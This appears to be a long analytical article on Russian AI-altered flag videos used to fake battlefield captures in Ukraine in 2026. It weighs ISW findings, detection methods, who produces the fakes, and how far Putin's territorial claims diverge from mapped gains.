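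The two questions still affect each other. Most soldiers don't get 15 kilometres past the front line, so a flag video from that far away deserves more suspicion than one from the next village. In the invented example, its starting probability of being fake would be higher than 30 percent. That adjustment is reasonable, but if analysts call a clip fake because Ukraine holds the village, they can't also cite the fake clip as evidence that Ukraine holds it.

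### New working methods

Besides advising analysts to examine the soldiers and flags, ISW called on open-source researchers in September to develop "responsible tradecraft" for telling altered footage from real footage. On 5 December, according to NV, ISW wrote that analysts need reliable methods for detecting generative AI in combat videos and keeping it from affecting their conclusions. NV's summary doesn't include any specific methods.

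In its daily reports, ISW now distinguishes between footage that "may be" AI-generated and footage that "likely" is, and sometimes declines to judge. It also maps infiltration on a separate layer, which limits the damage from a convincing fake because footage of a single flag no longer has to change the area that ISW shows as captured.

The research also suggests that analysts should save the earliest copy of a clip, before reposting degrades the traces of fakery, and use several detectors that look for different things. Liu and colleagues found that the main types of detector have complementary strengths.

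Developers could also adapt their tools to Telegram. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes a way to estimate a platform's compression settings from a few uploaded videos and then imitate that compression. Detectors trained on videos with the imitated compression did about as well as those trained on videos actually shared on the platforms. The experiment used videos of manipulated faces, so someone would have to repeat it with drone footage.

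ISW's September study also warned that Russian sources might start to use AI-made satellite images, though it did not report a case of them doing so. Google Earth had introduced an AI tool, Nano Banana, that let users alter satellite images with written instructions. According to ISW, online posts indicated that users had got round Google's rules and made fake images of military sites.

Faked satellite images would undermine some of the best checks on flag videos. If analysts took a satellite image from a social media post, a faker could supply both the video and the image that seems to confirm it. Analysts can avoid this by getting the image directly from the satellite company's archive, and ideally a second one from a different company.

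## Who makes the videos, and are they centrally directed?

Nobody has publicly identified who made any of these videos. Analysts can see who posted a clip, which unit it credits and when it appeared, but have to infer the rest. ISW has drawn two different conclusions from this kind of evidence.

On 10 May, ISW wrote that the growing sophistication of the flag videos, including the use of AI, suggested that the Kremlin was running "a coordinated campaign" to support the high command's claims. In September, ISW described the AI-altered footage as a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and some units, and did not think the practice was widespread, centralized or standardized in the army. ISW does not explain the change, which may not be complete, because the same study calls the footage part of a "deliberate cognitive warfare campaign". ISW uses "cognitive warfare" to mean trying to win by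 shaping what an opponent believes and therefore what he decides. Daniel Mealie of ISW also described the footage as both grassroots and part of a deliberate campaign when he spoke to the Financial Times, according to NV.

The two descriptions conflict only if "campaign" means that somebody plans the fakes, rather than that many people are pushing the same message. The study's wording allows both readings, since much of it is about "Russian sources", a term that covers everyone from a lone blogger to the Ministry of Defence.

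### The case for a central plan

In May, ISW judged who was behind the videos mainly by their production quality, citing the winter's edited montages and then the use of AI. A montage of real flags from several villages takes some organisation, because somebody has to collect footage from the units involved. AI footage takes much less, because one person with drone video and a video model can now fake several flag-raisings. Polish is therefore now weak evidence of who is behind a video.

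The clustering of the videos in early May is better evidence of central direction, but it also has a simpler explanation. If many units had to show progress by Victory Day, their fakes would appear at about the same time even if nobody coordinated them.

The events of 3 July are harder to explain this way. The ministry published at least 10 flag clips from Kostiantynivka on the day Putin met his commanders. Somebody must have gathered that footage from the troops and probably knew when it would be needed. According to ISW's notes, its four suspect clips from 3 and 4 July came from the ministry, TASS, the blogger Southern Republic and the channel Lost Armour. The date of the ministry's post is doubtful, but the TASS post is more troubling because detection software flagged its footage as AI-altered with high confidence.

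So at least the publicity was centrally planned that day. But a request for flag footage by a certain date isn't an order to fake it. A unit that had reached its objective could send a real clip, while one that hadn't would have to admit it or get a clip some other way.

In November 2025, a prominent Russian blogger affiliated with the Kremlin also accused state media of inventing some territorial gains and using AI to make videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025). The accusation deserves some weight because it embarrasses the blogger's own side. But surrender videos can be set anywhere and don't have to show that a particular unit took a particular village. Even if state media made the surrender videos, the flag videos could come from somewhere else.

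### Which units and channels appear

ISW found at least 10 regiments and brigades "featured" in the suspect footage. Some of them may not have made the videos, because a blogger can credit a brigade without its knowledge. Eight of the units were operating in the fortress belt, the Kremlin's priority. The main exceptions are the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade, which fights further south-west, and the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment in Kharkiv Oblast, which Divgen credited with taking Bilyi Kolodiaz.

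A few channels also account for much of the footage. The notes to ISW's study link to about 30 different posts of suspect videos. Two bloggers posted nearly half of these, with ten from Voin DV and four from Southern Republic. Another seven are from official channels: three from the ministry, two from the 3rd Combined Arms Army, and one each from TASS and the 1442nd Motorized Rifle Regiment. The links are ISW's examples rather than a full list, and some may lead to the same footage. Still, they look more like the work of a small group of regular posters than an army-wide practice.

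Voin DV's favourite unit is the 36th Brigade, which has fought around Oleksandrivka since November 2025. The blogger credited it with seizing seven settlements, all more than 10 kilometres beyond the front line. The brigade would have benefited from good publicity, as it had been suffering heavy casualties and losing ground to Ukrainian counterattacks since January. On 4 March the Ukrainian observer Kostiantyn Mashovets reported that the command of the brigade's parent formation, the 29th Combined Arms Army, had investigated the brigade and found that it had exaggerated how much ground it held.

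If Mashovets is right, the brigade was making false claims months before ISW saw the first AI-altered flag video, and its superiors objected. Their objection counts against the idea that they ordered the exaggeration. But Mashovets is on the Ukrainian side and was describing an internal Russian inquiry, so his report calls for some caution.

ISW says that Voin DV's posts are probably helping the 36th Brigade hide its failures, but it does not show that the brigade supplied the blogger with the clips. ISW's notes identify Voin DV as the source of the 14 August montage, which denied Ukrainian gains in the area where the brigade had been losing ground. That fits ISW's explanation, but a patriotic blogger might have posted it without prompting. One of the eight posts that ISW cites on the brigade came from the ministry, so the posts did not come only from bloggers.

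The evidence against the 3rd Combined Arms Army is stronger because its own Telegram channel posted at least two suspect clips. According to ISW's notes, one is the August footage from Pyskunivka that detection software flagged with high confidence. So an official military channel very probably published an AI-altered video of a village that the chief of the General Staff said Russia had taken. The channel's staff may have made the video or received it from a subordinate unit and not looked closely.

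This army was also struggling. ISW assessed that its combat effectiveness had declined since June and that it could manage only small-group infiltration towards Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. The Ukrainian general Oleksandr Bakulin said in June that the army's units were short of men and feared their commanders. Bakulin had reason to portray his enemy as weak, but ISW also thought the army was weak.

"Grassroots" doesn't fit well as a description of videos involving a combined arms army, a large formation that commands several brigades. Three brigades and a regiment under the 3rd Army appear in the suspect footage. A separate formation with a similar name, the 3rd Army Corps, appears with its subordinate units in three suspect videos from the summer and in the Druzhkivka clip that Katola described in November. The ministry, Southern Republic and the 1442nd Regiment's official channel all helped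 spread the summer videos.

The fakes might therefore be directed from the middle of the chain of command, by the headquarters or press office of an army or corps. No document or witness confirms this, and ISW does not discuss it. Soldiers who received an instruction from an army headquarters would see it as central direction, even if nobody in Moscow knew about it.

### Can both views be right?

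The evidence is better explained by videos being made without central direction and then amplified by officials than by either of these alone. A unit or a friendly blogger makes a clip to support a claim. Officials who want to make the same claim can benefit from a fake without having ordered it, and they have little reason to examine it.

If the ministry ran the production itself, the fakes would probably be more consistent and less concentrated in a few units. The ministry would also have been unlikely to let the video of the three-metre soldier from Bilyi Kolodiaz be published, or to leave Russian bloggers free to ridicule the practice. However, a competent central studio would leave fewer visible faults, so analysts might have missed its videos.

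In June, officials might have been fooled by the videos they posted. But by mid-July, when a Russian army press service denounced the Ukrainian flag video from Kostiantynivka, the army clearly had people who knew how to look for fakes. Within two weeks, the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip had given the ministry another reason to check footage from its own side. Yet in October it published the Dobropillia clip, even though the flag in it was visibly faulty. Somebody at the ministry was careless or didn't mind that the clip was fake. The public evidence can't show which, but either could have happened without an order to make fakes.

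Officials also use real footage to make false claims about Russian advances. On 29 July, according to ISW, the press service of the Southern Grouping of Forces said that part of the 1008th Motorized Rifle Regiment was operating inside Druzhkivka. As proof, it posted the video filmed at the "Druzhkivka" sign, which stands outside the city. Conflict Intelligence Team treated the soldier in that video as a genuine infiltrator. The regiment belongs to the 3rd Army Corps, which also appears in the suspect AI videos.

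### Why fake a capture?

ISW suggests that some units may fake videos to convince their superiors that they have met Kremlin deadlines, while others may do so to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public. These motives should produce different kinds of fake, because only the second requires publishing the video. A unit that only needs to convince a general would be foolish to post its video on Telegram, where thousands of people might examine it.

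The Bilyi Kolodiaz clip may have started as a private deception, if the blogger Anatoliy Radov is right that the original footage came from the commander's private chat. Radov doesn't establish who altered it, and it could have been an officer, a press worker or a blogger. Donetskaya Pekhota tells a similar story about a commander who sent his superiors flag videos to hide lost ground. ISW would count such fakes only if somebody leaked them, so there may be many more that outsiders have never seen.

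The Russian command reportedly wanted to take all of Donetsk Oblast by the end of 2026, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 30, 2026* (2026). The day before that assessment, a Russian blogger wrote that Russian forces would not even take Sloviansk that year. Officers in the fortress belt therefore had to show progress towards a goal that at least some on their own side considered impossible.

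The 127th Regiment, which was fighting around Vovchansk, had also been under scrutiny for months before the July clip. In January the Ukrainian 16th Army Corps reported that Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, who commands Russia's Northern Grouping of Forces, had appointed a commission to find out why the offensive there was making no progress. In April the corps said that a motorized assault by the regiment had failed. On 29 May Russian sources claimed that the regiment had taken the village of Karaichne, but ISW still did not consider the village under Russian control three months later.

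An officer in that position who reports no progress is in trouble straight away. If he sends two men to raise a real flag, he may lose soldiers he can't replace. An AI fake is cheap and gets him into trouble only if somebody notices. Cheap video models made it possible to produce visual evidence without risking anyone's life, though they didn't create the pressure to lie.

When the ministry announced that Russia had taken Bilyi Kolodiaz, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov sent congratulatory telegrams to the 127th Regiment and another unit, according to the news site Life.ru. Such public praise gives a commander a reason to want credit for a capture even if his superiors already know roughly where the front line is.

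Bloggers have their own incentives. Those who follow particular formations probably depend on them for footage and access, which makes it awkward to question a clip. ISW reported in July that Putin had said he sometimes reads bloggers and that some of them do good work. A post praising a brigade might therefore reach him without going through the chain of command.

Criticizing the leadership can be dangerous. Yegor Guzenko, the main administrator of the pro-war channel Thirteenth, attacked Putin's conduct of the war in a series of posts on 24 April. ISW's May report cites the channel as saying that his regiment's command sent him to an assault unit about three days later, although he had not recovered from a double leg fracture. He had not been in touch by 8 May. Another channel, Voevoda Veshaet, reported the arrest of its administrator, Alexei Zemtsov, a former helicopter pilot who had complained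 of censorship in April. He was in pre-trial detention on charges that the channel called unrelated.

Neither man is known to have got into trouble for exposing a fake flag, and many Russian bloggers mocked the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip. But these cases make it look safer to exaggerate the army's success than to criticize the people in charge. This way, the Kremlin can influence what bloggers publish without telling anyone to make a video.

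### How solid are the reports of dismissals?

According to two reports, neither of them well sourced, the Russian army has dismissed officers for using AI fakes. If that is true, the army probably didn't order them to make the fakes.

The first concerns the commanders of the 127th Regiment and its 1st Battalion. On 30 July, ISW wrote that a source covering the Northern Grouping had "observed rumors" that the army had replaced both men, "possibly" because of their involvement in the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip. In September, ISW wrote that such a source had claimed on 30 July that Nikiforov dismissed the two men after the unit published the clip. It also stated without qualification that Russian commanders "have punished subordinates" for using AI-altered footage. ISW describes the source the same way and gives the same date both times, so this is almost certainly the same claim. The July version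 is safer to rely on because ISW mentions no new evidence for the firmer wording.

On the same day, the source also suggested that Russian forces had not taken Mohrytsia, Mala Slobidka or Yurchenkove, three villages the ministry had just claimed, so it doesn't simply repeat the army's line. That independence makes it more credible than an official channel, but it may also be readier to repeat rumours that embarrass the command. Nikiforov's earlier inquiry makes the dismissals plausible, though it doesn't confirm them.

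If the rumour was true, it is strange that the ministry then claimed Bilyi Kolodiaz. It did so on 3 August, seven days after Divgen posted the clip and four days after the reported dismissals, and also claimed the village of Ustynivka, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The state broadcaster Vesti reported the same day that Belousov had congratulated "the command and personnel" of the 127th Regiment and the 128th Motorized Rifle Brigade.

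According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, TASS also cited an unnamed source in the Russian security services who said the 128th Brigade and the 71st Guards Motorized Rifle Division (the parent formation of the 127th Regiment) had destroyed a surrounded Ukrainian force. The source said the defenders included three Ukrainian brigades and some border guard detachments. But in the same few days, Conflict Intelligence Team reported that isolated Russian soldiers were only just reaching the settlement.

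Belousov's congratulations don't disprove the dismissals. A new commander may already have taken over, and a ministry clerk could have written the telegrams from a standard text. The 128th Brigade may also have given the ministry a separate reason to claim the capture. But if Nikiforov did remove the two officers over the video, the defence minister congratulated their regiment within a few days on the capture that the video had falsely shown. Other officers could reasonably conclude that the two men were removed because the fake was poorly made.

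The fakes continued after the reported dismissals. ISW counted slightly more suspect videos in August than in July, and Voin DV and the 3rd Army's channel both posted suspect footage in late August. Some of the people responsible may not have heard the rumour, and bloggers outside the army had less to fear from it.

The second report, by Rob Lee on 5 December, concerns the removal of a regiment commander in the Central Grouping of Forces, near Dobropillia. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield “Victories”*, Lee also said the officer was removed for presenting AI-manipulated videos as evidence of advances that never took place. NV, summarizing the same ISW assessment, attributes only the removal to Lee and the reason to ISW, so it is unclear whether the link to AI comes from Lee's information or from ISW's interpretation of it.

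Lee, a named analyst, is a better source than an anonymous channel passing on rumours, but neither outlet explains how he knew. UNITED24 Media says that ISW could not verify the report and that no official Russian military source had commented. If the report is accurate, this is the clearer case of an officer deceiving his own command, since he reportedly presented the videos to his superiors himself. At Bilyi Kolodiaz, nobody has established whether the two commanders made the clip, approved it or only led the unit it featured.

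Outsiders could check the December report by seeing whether the command withdrew the regiment's claims to any captures the officer invented, as it should have if it removed him for lying. Nobody can do this yet because neither the officer nor his regiment has been named.

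## How far are Russian claims from measured gains, and does the Kremlin know?

On 1 October 2026, Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy forum, that Russia had taken control of 1,301 square kilometres in September. ISW calculated that Russia had lost more ground than it gained that month. No independent map shows gains close to Putin's figure, partly because he and the mapmakers were counting different things.

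### What counts as a gain

A gross gain is all the ground an army takes in a given period. A net gain is the gross gain minus the ground it loses. If Russia takes 100 square kilometres near one city and Ukraine retakes 120 near another, Russia has a gross gain of 100 and a net loss of 20. Putin said that Russia had "put under control" 1,301 square kilometres, according to *Путин сообщил о территории в 1301 кв. км*, Тюлюбаева's (2026) report for the state broadcaster Vesti. That is a gross figure, so the fairest comparison is with other gross figures.

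Counting infiltrated ground can turn a Russian net loss into a net gain. On 8 September, ISW calculated that over the previous six months Russia had a net loss of 195.19 square kilometres if infiltrated ground was excluded, and a net gain of 361.47 if it was included. Russian soldiers had reached many new places, but their army had established control of few of them.

Mapmakers also draw the front line by different rules and update it at different speeds. For September, DeepState recorded a Russian gain of 154 square kilometres, while the Black Bird Group recorded a net loss of 190, according to Командиры Провала's *1301 км² на «Валдае» и минус 80 на карте* (2026). The site ("Commanders of Failure") campaigns against the Russian command, so its figures call for some caution. DeepState may not count ground that passes from the grey zone to Ukraine as a Russian loss, which would make its figure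 closer to Russia's gross gain than its net gain. Ukraine also kept quiet about its offensive near Lyman until 15 September, and a map that relies on public footage would have been slow to show the results.

In mid-August both armies published videos of their flags in about 10 villages where three south-eastern provinces meet. Meduza's *Putin announced battlefield encirclements that the evidence doesn’t show* (2026) described the situation there as unclear, with Ukraine probably having lost some of the ground again. ISW considered the settlements in the Russian montage of 14 August liberated by Ukraine, after software flagged the scenes from six of them as possible fakes. The two sets of villages probably overlap, and if so, the fakes may account for part of this disagreement.

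### The figures side by side

The table gives each figure in square kilometres.

| Period | Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Putin | 1,301 | Ground taken |
| September, to the 19th | Russian Ministry of Defence | More than 670 | Ground taken |
| September | Boris Rozhin, pro-Kremlin blogger | 658 | Ground taken |
| September | Slivochny Kapriz, pro-Russian mapping project | 177.1 | Growth in Russian-held area |
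| September | DeepState | 154 | Russian gain |
| September | ISW | 175.54 gained, 256.35 lost | Net loss of 80.81 |
| September | ISW, with infiltration | 143.2 gained, 318.38 lost | Net loss of 175.18 |
| September | Black Bird Group | −190 | Net loss |
| 2026, as stated in September | Putin | About 6,500 | Ground taken |
| 2026, to 19 September | Russian Ministry of Defence | More than 5,300 | Ground taken |
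| 2026, as cited by the Financial Times | Open-source estimates | At most 1,500 | Growth in Russian-held area |
| January to October 2026 | ISW | 119 | Net gain |

The best check on Putin's September claim is the Russian mapping project Slivochny Kapriz, which has no reason to hide Russian success. UNITED24 Media reports that the project measured growth of 177.1 square kilometres, less than two square kilometres from ISW's gross figure. Putin's number is more than seven times either figure and about twice even Rozhin's total. If the project's figure is net, as the word "growth" suggests, the two maps show similar Russian gains but different losses.

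ISW's figure for Russian gains in September falls from 175.54 to 143.2 square kilometers when it includes infiltrated ground. NV's *Putin claims Russia seized 1,301 square kilometers in September* (2026) prints both figures without explaining the difference. Russian soldiers had probably infiltrated some of the 175.54 square kilometers earlier and consolidated it in September. That ground counts as a new gain when ISW measures only control, but not when ISW also counts infiltration, because it was already on the map. The Ukrainian figure rises in the wider count because it includes places that Ukraine cleared of infiltrators.

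The Russian figures don't fit together well either. On the morning of 19 September the ministry claimed more than 670 square kilometres for the month so far. To reach the 1,301 that Putin claimed for all of September, the army would have had to speed up from under 40 square kilometres a day to more than 50. The ministry's total for the year was just over 5,300 on 19 September. Adding the rest of Putin's September claim brings it to about 5,900, some 600 short of the figure he gave on television that month.

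ISW's net 119 and the "at most 1,500" that the Financial Times cited can both be right. The 119 comes second-hand, from UNN, but it agrees with ISW's other results. UNITED24 Media reports that by 19 September ISW had confirmed the "capture" of 147.7 square kilometres since January, while Ukraine had liberated at least 972.56. The 147.7 must be a net figure, since otherwise Russia would have had a net loss of more than 800 square kilometres over that period. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which republishes ISW's work, records a net Russian loss of 27.29 square kilometres in October. Subtracting that from 147.7 leaves about 120.

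Adding the territory Ukraine liberated to Russia's net gain of 147.7 square kilometres gives a gross gain of about 1,120 by 19 September, which is consistent with "at most 1,500". Accounts of the Financial Times article don't name the trackers behind the higher number, and some of those trackers may record fewer Ukrainian gains.

NV's *Putin fed Steve Witkoff false front picture to claim fake strategic initiative* (2026) reports an ISW assessment of 21 October that puts Russia's net gain at roughly 73 square kilometres, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It may cover a different period, or ISW may have revised its map afterwards.

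### Real advances behind the false ones

Russia was advancing in some places, but Putin exaggerated its gains. On 1 September he claimed that Russia had gained 270 square kilometres in Donetsk Oblast in August. ISW found gains of 73.14 square kilometres, or 104.44 including areas of infiltration. Putin also said that Russian troops were between one and a half and four kilometres from the outskirts of Sloviansk, Kramatorsk and Druzhkivka. He was nearly right about Druzhkivka, because Meduza placed Russian positions in Raiske, four kilometres from the city. But he understated the distance to Sloviansk, which the head of the city's military administration put at seven to 10 kilometres, according to ISW.

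Meduza described the Ukrainian defences between Dobropillia and Druzhkivka as being in "full-blown crisis" at the time. Further south, near Orikhiv, a Russian division had broken through a line in two weeks after failing to do so for two years.

Putin said less about his army's real progress at Kupiansk. Russian troops had been retaking parts of the city that they lost in the winter, but he could not easily announce these gains because he had already declared the whole city captured the previous autumn.

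By October the overall balance was worse for Russia. ISW found that Russia lost ground in Donetsk Oblast, its priority, and in every other sector except Sumy and Zaporizhzhia oblasts. Jomini of the West, using Ukrainian military data, recorded a sixth consecutive week of net Russian territorial losses at the end of November, though that week's loss was the smallest of the six.

### From a battalion to the president

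According to the Financial Times' source, news of a capture passes through colonels, generals and the General Staff, and the troops have already retreated by the time it reaches Putin. The next orders are given as if the troops were still there, and according to Журавльов, the source said both sides suffer huge losses as a result.

In this account, the first report may have been true. A few men did enter the village, but nobody corrected the report when they died or withdrew. Infiltration probably makes this common, because soldiers can reach a village in the morning and be gone by night.

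A Russian blogger who calls himself Admin described how a faked video can mislead Russian headquarters, according to Rydman, who drew on a translation by the British historian Chris Owen. A battalion sends an AI-altered flag video to its regiment, whose commander doesn't know it is false and passes it up. Headquarters concludes that the area is in Russian hands and plans accordingly. "Then people go there" and take a beating, the blogger wrote. He had himself shared an official report of a captured village, then heard from soldiers at the front that the Ukrainians were still in it.

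Neither account specifies a unit, a village or a date. But the two men describe the same result, and one is close to the Kremlin while the other is in touch with soldiers.

A failed assault can also end up reported as an advance without anyone telling an outright lie. The opinion piece *Putin Is Delusional. But He Is Also Lied To* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) gives the example of a commander who reports after a failed assault that his unit has "improved tactical positions". His superior softens this a little more. By the time the report has passed through several headquarters, it describes an advance, and staff officers set the next objective and deadline as if that advance had happened.

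These errors add up. Rob Lee told Kirichenko (2026) that Russian commanders have maps showing their forces 10 to 15 kilometres ahead of their real positions. His claim appears in *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank. Lee does not explain how he knows this or how many headquarters it applies to. But on such a map, an order to advance two kilometres could mean crossing 12 or more, most of it under Ukrainian drones. The soldiers would also have no friendly positions to start from, and Russian gunners might hold their fire on Ukrainian trenches because the map shows their own men there.

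### "Pretty reports"

Russian military bloggers call these false accounts "pretty reports". In early September they complained that the reports exaggerated Russian advances so badly that they were harming operations, according to UNN's *ISW: культура лжи в рф вредит ее способности воевать* (2026). In mid-November they were still complaining, and called the false claims "disgraceful", according to NV's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026).

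Some bloggers credit Russian forces with less ground than Western analysts do. On 8 September, one blogger listed several areas around Lyman where he said Russian forces held no positions. The Institute for the Study of War had previously seen either evidence or claims of Russian advances there. The same day, a Kremlin-affiliated blogger conceded that Ukrainian troops could still get around a supposed encirclement near Vovchansk and rotate their men. The Russian Defence Ministry was claiming that the encirclement had "tightened", although it had not claimed to have captured two of the villages the army would need to complete it.

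These bloggers support the war, but they object to the reports because they think the reports get Russian soldiers killed. Lee says commanders send more men to attack ground they have already claimed, a practice Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin described at Kostiantynivka in June. Commanders also order soldiers forward to hold up a flag for a picture, according to Lee, who says Ukraine has inflicted heavy losses on units that do this.

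Nobody has counted these deaths separately. The Ukrainian General Staff put Russian losses at 54,400 killed or seriously wounded in October, the highest monthly total of the war up to then, and Kirichenko cites its November figure as 68,104. Both totals come from Russia's enemy and include losses of every kind. They are consistent with the bloggers' complaint but don't measure what share of the casualties false reports caused.

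### Is Putin deceived?

Lee thinks that Putin "likely believes the situation on the frontline is better than it really is". ISW went further on 8 September, stating as fact that systematic lying by the military had "severely distorted" Putin's understanding of the war. By 2 October it was more careful. It called the 1,301 figure "so far from reality as to resemble hallucinations", but said it could not determine whether Putin was knowingly giving false numbers or relying on bad reports. The later position is better because ISW has no access to what Putin reads.

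Sviatohirsk is the favourite example of those who think Putin is deceived. He announced its capture on 1 September, and within days a Ukrainian general was walking around the town. They argue that if Putin had known the truth, he would have chosen a claim that was harder to disprove. Zhuravlov also treats the faked footage from Sviatohirsk as a sign that Putin relies on false reports, but it appeared on 5 September, four days after Putin spoke, so it looks more like an attempt to back up his claim than the source of it. Putin could have seen an earlier clip in private, but nobody has reported one.

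It is also unclear whether the Sviatohirsk story came from the troops. Meduza noted that Putin's announcements on 1 September surprised even Telegram channels whose authors probably work at the headquarters responsible for those sectors. If the people who should have sent the report had never heard of it, someone higher up may have invented the claim or misread a more modest report.

### Or does he know?

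Putin has had chances to hear a different account of the fighting. In June he met soldiers and told them that infantry assaults were still the decisive part of the campaign. Members of assault units tried to give him a different message, according to Re: Russia (2026), a Russian analytical project. It found "deliberate manipulation" in his description of the battlefield, because he was repeating arguments from six or seven months earlier while the advance in May and June was the slowest since 2023. The repetition is suspicious, but it could also happen if his staff kept giving him the same briefing.

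He also knows that people doubt him. At the press conference on 1 September he attributed his information to the General Staff and "other agencies" and called the picture "fairly objective". Generals would find it hard to deceive him for long if the other agencies report independently, but if those agencies mostly copy the army's figures, he may wrongly take their reports as confirmation.

The army seems to pass on some bad news. Pavlo Palisa, a deputy head of Zelensky's office, said in September that the Russian military had asked the political leadership to move the deadline for taking the Donbas from the end of 2026 to 31 March 2027. Palisa is a Ukrainian official describing internal Russian discussions, so this may be wrong. If he is right, the generals were admitting that they were behind schedule, whatever they claimed about particular villages. A source that covers Russia's Western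 Grouping of Forces reported that the command was listing men to stay in Kupiansk for the winter. The source took this to mean that the command did not expect the fighting there to end in the autumn, a year after Putin had declared the city taken.

ISW thought in October that Ukraine's successes might be forcing Putin to rely more on missile and drone strikes over the winter, after years of counting on a slow but constant advance. If Putin really believed that his army was taking 1,301 square kilometres a month, he would have less need to change strategy, though he could want both the advance and the strikes.

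*As Russia's invasion falters, Putin boasts of imaginary victories* (Dickinson, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says Putin "was caught lying" in September. It attributes his boasts to unease about the gap between Russia's pretensions and its army's performance. Such unease would be a good motive for lying, but the false claim alone doesn't establish that he knew it was false.

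Putin probably knows that the war is going more slowly than he says, but probably doesn't know exactly where his troops are. He has set goals that reward good news, and he finds that news useful, so he needn't decide whether to believe a particular report. ISW likewise says the Kremlin tolerates the army's lies and tries to benefit from them, but also becomes more confident because of them.

Dara Massicot's point that nobody inside Russia holds the Kremlin to account for its claims applies whether Putin is deceived or lying. No opposition politician or television reporter would ask him why Ukrainians were filming in a town he claimed to have captured. He therefore wouldn't learn from them that he had been misled, and he would face no consequences at home if he had lied. Because nobody challenges him, he would say much the same thing whether he believed it or not, so his speeches can't settle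 the question.

No public evidence shows which flag videos Putin has seen, or whether he has seen any of the AI-altered ones. The Financial Times' source described reports, not videos, and Admin's account goes no higher than a headquarters well below the Kremlin. Orders to attack from a village that Russia doesn't hold are evidence that somebody in the chain of command believed a false report, but that person could be a division commander rather than someone in the Kremlin.

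### How much do the videos add?

Russian leaders were exaggerating gains before AI-faked flag videos appeared. On 2 October 2025, Putin claimed that Russian forces held two-thirds of Kupiansk, but ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 2, 2025* (2025) reported evidence for only 14 percent. Later that month, Gerasimov reported progress at several towns, including Vovchansk, where ISW could confirm a Russian hold on only about 23 percent (*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 26, 2025*, 2025). The Moscow Times' *Russia inflates battlefield gains after a costly summer offensive* (2025) cited analysts who were already warning that inflated reports fed Putin's conviction that he was winning.

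The exaggeration has grown. In October 2025 Putin claimed gains of about 4,900 square kilometres for the year, while ISW could verify 3,561, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin still believes Russia can outlast the West and Ukraine* (2025). His figure was about 1.4 times ISW's. The 6,500 square kilometres he claimed for 2026 is more than four times the highest open-source estimate. Massicot told the Financial Times that the gap was widening.

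Russia's real advance slowed while its claims did not, which is a simpler explanation for the widening gap between them than the AI-altered videos that became common in the same period. ISW recorded Russian forces seizing 505.55 square kilometres in August 2025 and 90.35 in August 2026. The army had promised to take all of Donetsk Oblast by the end of the year, so it needed to invent much more progress in the second summer than in the first.

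Many of the biggest claims don't depend on flag videos. On 1 September Putin said that several thousand Ukrainians were encircled near Vovchansk. A video of a soldier with a flag can't prove an encirclement, because that depends on where the surrounding troops are. Meduza found that the two Russian forces supposedly closing the ring were still about 25 kilometres apart.

A faked video of one captured village can still help to justify a false claim to a much larger area on the General Staff's map. The ministry's totals for 2026 average about 24 square kilometres per claimed settlement, most of which must be the surrounding fields. In October, the 10 settlements that ISW recorded as seized covered only 5.86 square kilometres in all.

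The videos probably matter most at lower headquarters. A regiment commander who doubts a battalion's claim to have taken a village can ask for proof, and a fake video may satisfy him. If headquarters also believes the video, the next group may walk into the village expecting friendly troops.

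## Do the videos persuade anyone outside Russia?

ISW thinks the videos are meant to persuade people outside Russia. In its September study, it argued that Putin expects to win a war of attrition in which Russia keeps advancing until either Ukraine's defences or Western support gives out. Foreigners who think Russia is winning everywhere may decide that arming Ukraine is pointless and press it to accept Russian terms. A faked capture makes the advance look faster than it is. According to UNITED24 Media, ISW also thought in June that the publicity around Kostiantynivka was meant to make the fall of the rest of Donetsk region look inevitable.

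A clip can have this effect only if people abroad see it or hear a claim based on it, believe it, and conclude from one village that Ukraine is losing the war. Governments then have to act on that conclusion. ISW documents the videos and infers their purpose, but its study contains no view counts or opinion surveys, and it doesn't trace any government's decision to a clip. Russian officials did use false claims of captures in diplomacy, but the videos probably didn't help them much.

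### Who sees the flag videos?

Most of the clips appear on Russian-language Telegram channels, whose audience presumably already supports the war. Even a popular military blogger such as Divgen has a small following by social media standards. A distant drone shot of a village few foreigners have heard of is also unlikely to go viral. Many people abroad probably first saw the clips in articles that exposed them, such as McHardy's piece for the Daily Beast, which presents them as a humiliation for Putin.

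Mapmakers are the main foreigners who study such footage closely. If a fake convinces them, people who rely on their maps will repeat the error without seeing the video. This is the most plausible way for a video with an AI-altered flag to mislead a foreign public, and it fits Ukrainian spokesman Vladyslav Voloshyn's view that distorted Russian reports are aimed at foreign researchers. ISW limits the damage by showing infiltration as a separate layer on its maps.

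### Would they believe it?

People can mistake AI video for real footage. In the test by Liang and colleagues, reviewers failed to recognise about 40 percent of the generated clips. But viewers who think a soldier is real may still doubt that his army holds the village, and even if they accept that it does, they may still expect Ukraine to survive.

Researchers could measure what the video adds by showing one group a written announcement that Russia had captured a town and another group the same announcement with a flag clip, then asking both groups who holds the town and who is likely to win the war. Neither ISW nor the accounts of the Financial Times article mention such an experiment on the flag videos.

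Press coverage is a rougher guide, but it suggests that the claims can backfire. Thirteen days after Russia announced the capture of Kostiantynivka, CNN published *Putin’s false claim of the capture of one Ukrainian town* (Paton Walsh, Butenko and Tarasova-Markina, 2026), which treated the announcement as evidence of how slowly Russia was advancing.

### The call with Trump

The best evidence that Russia used a false capture in diplomacy comes from the Kremlin. On 4 July 2026, the day after the Kostiantynivka announcement, Putin and Trump spoke for 85 minutes. In the Kremlin's *Commentary by Presidential Aide Yury Ushakov following Vladimir Putin’s telephone conversation* (2026), Putin's foreign policy aide said that the European "party of war" had a false perception of the front and that Putin had outlined "the real situation on the battlefield". Ushakov then called control of Kostiantynivka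 an important stage in taking all of Donetsk province.

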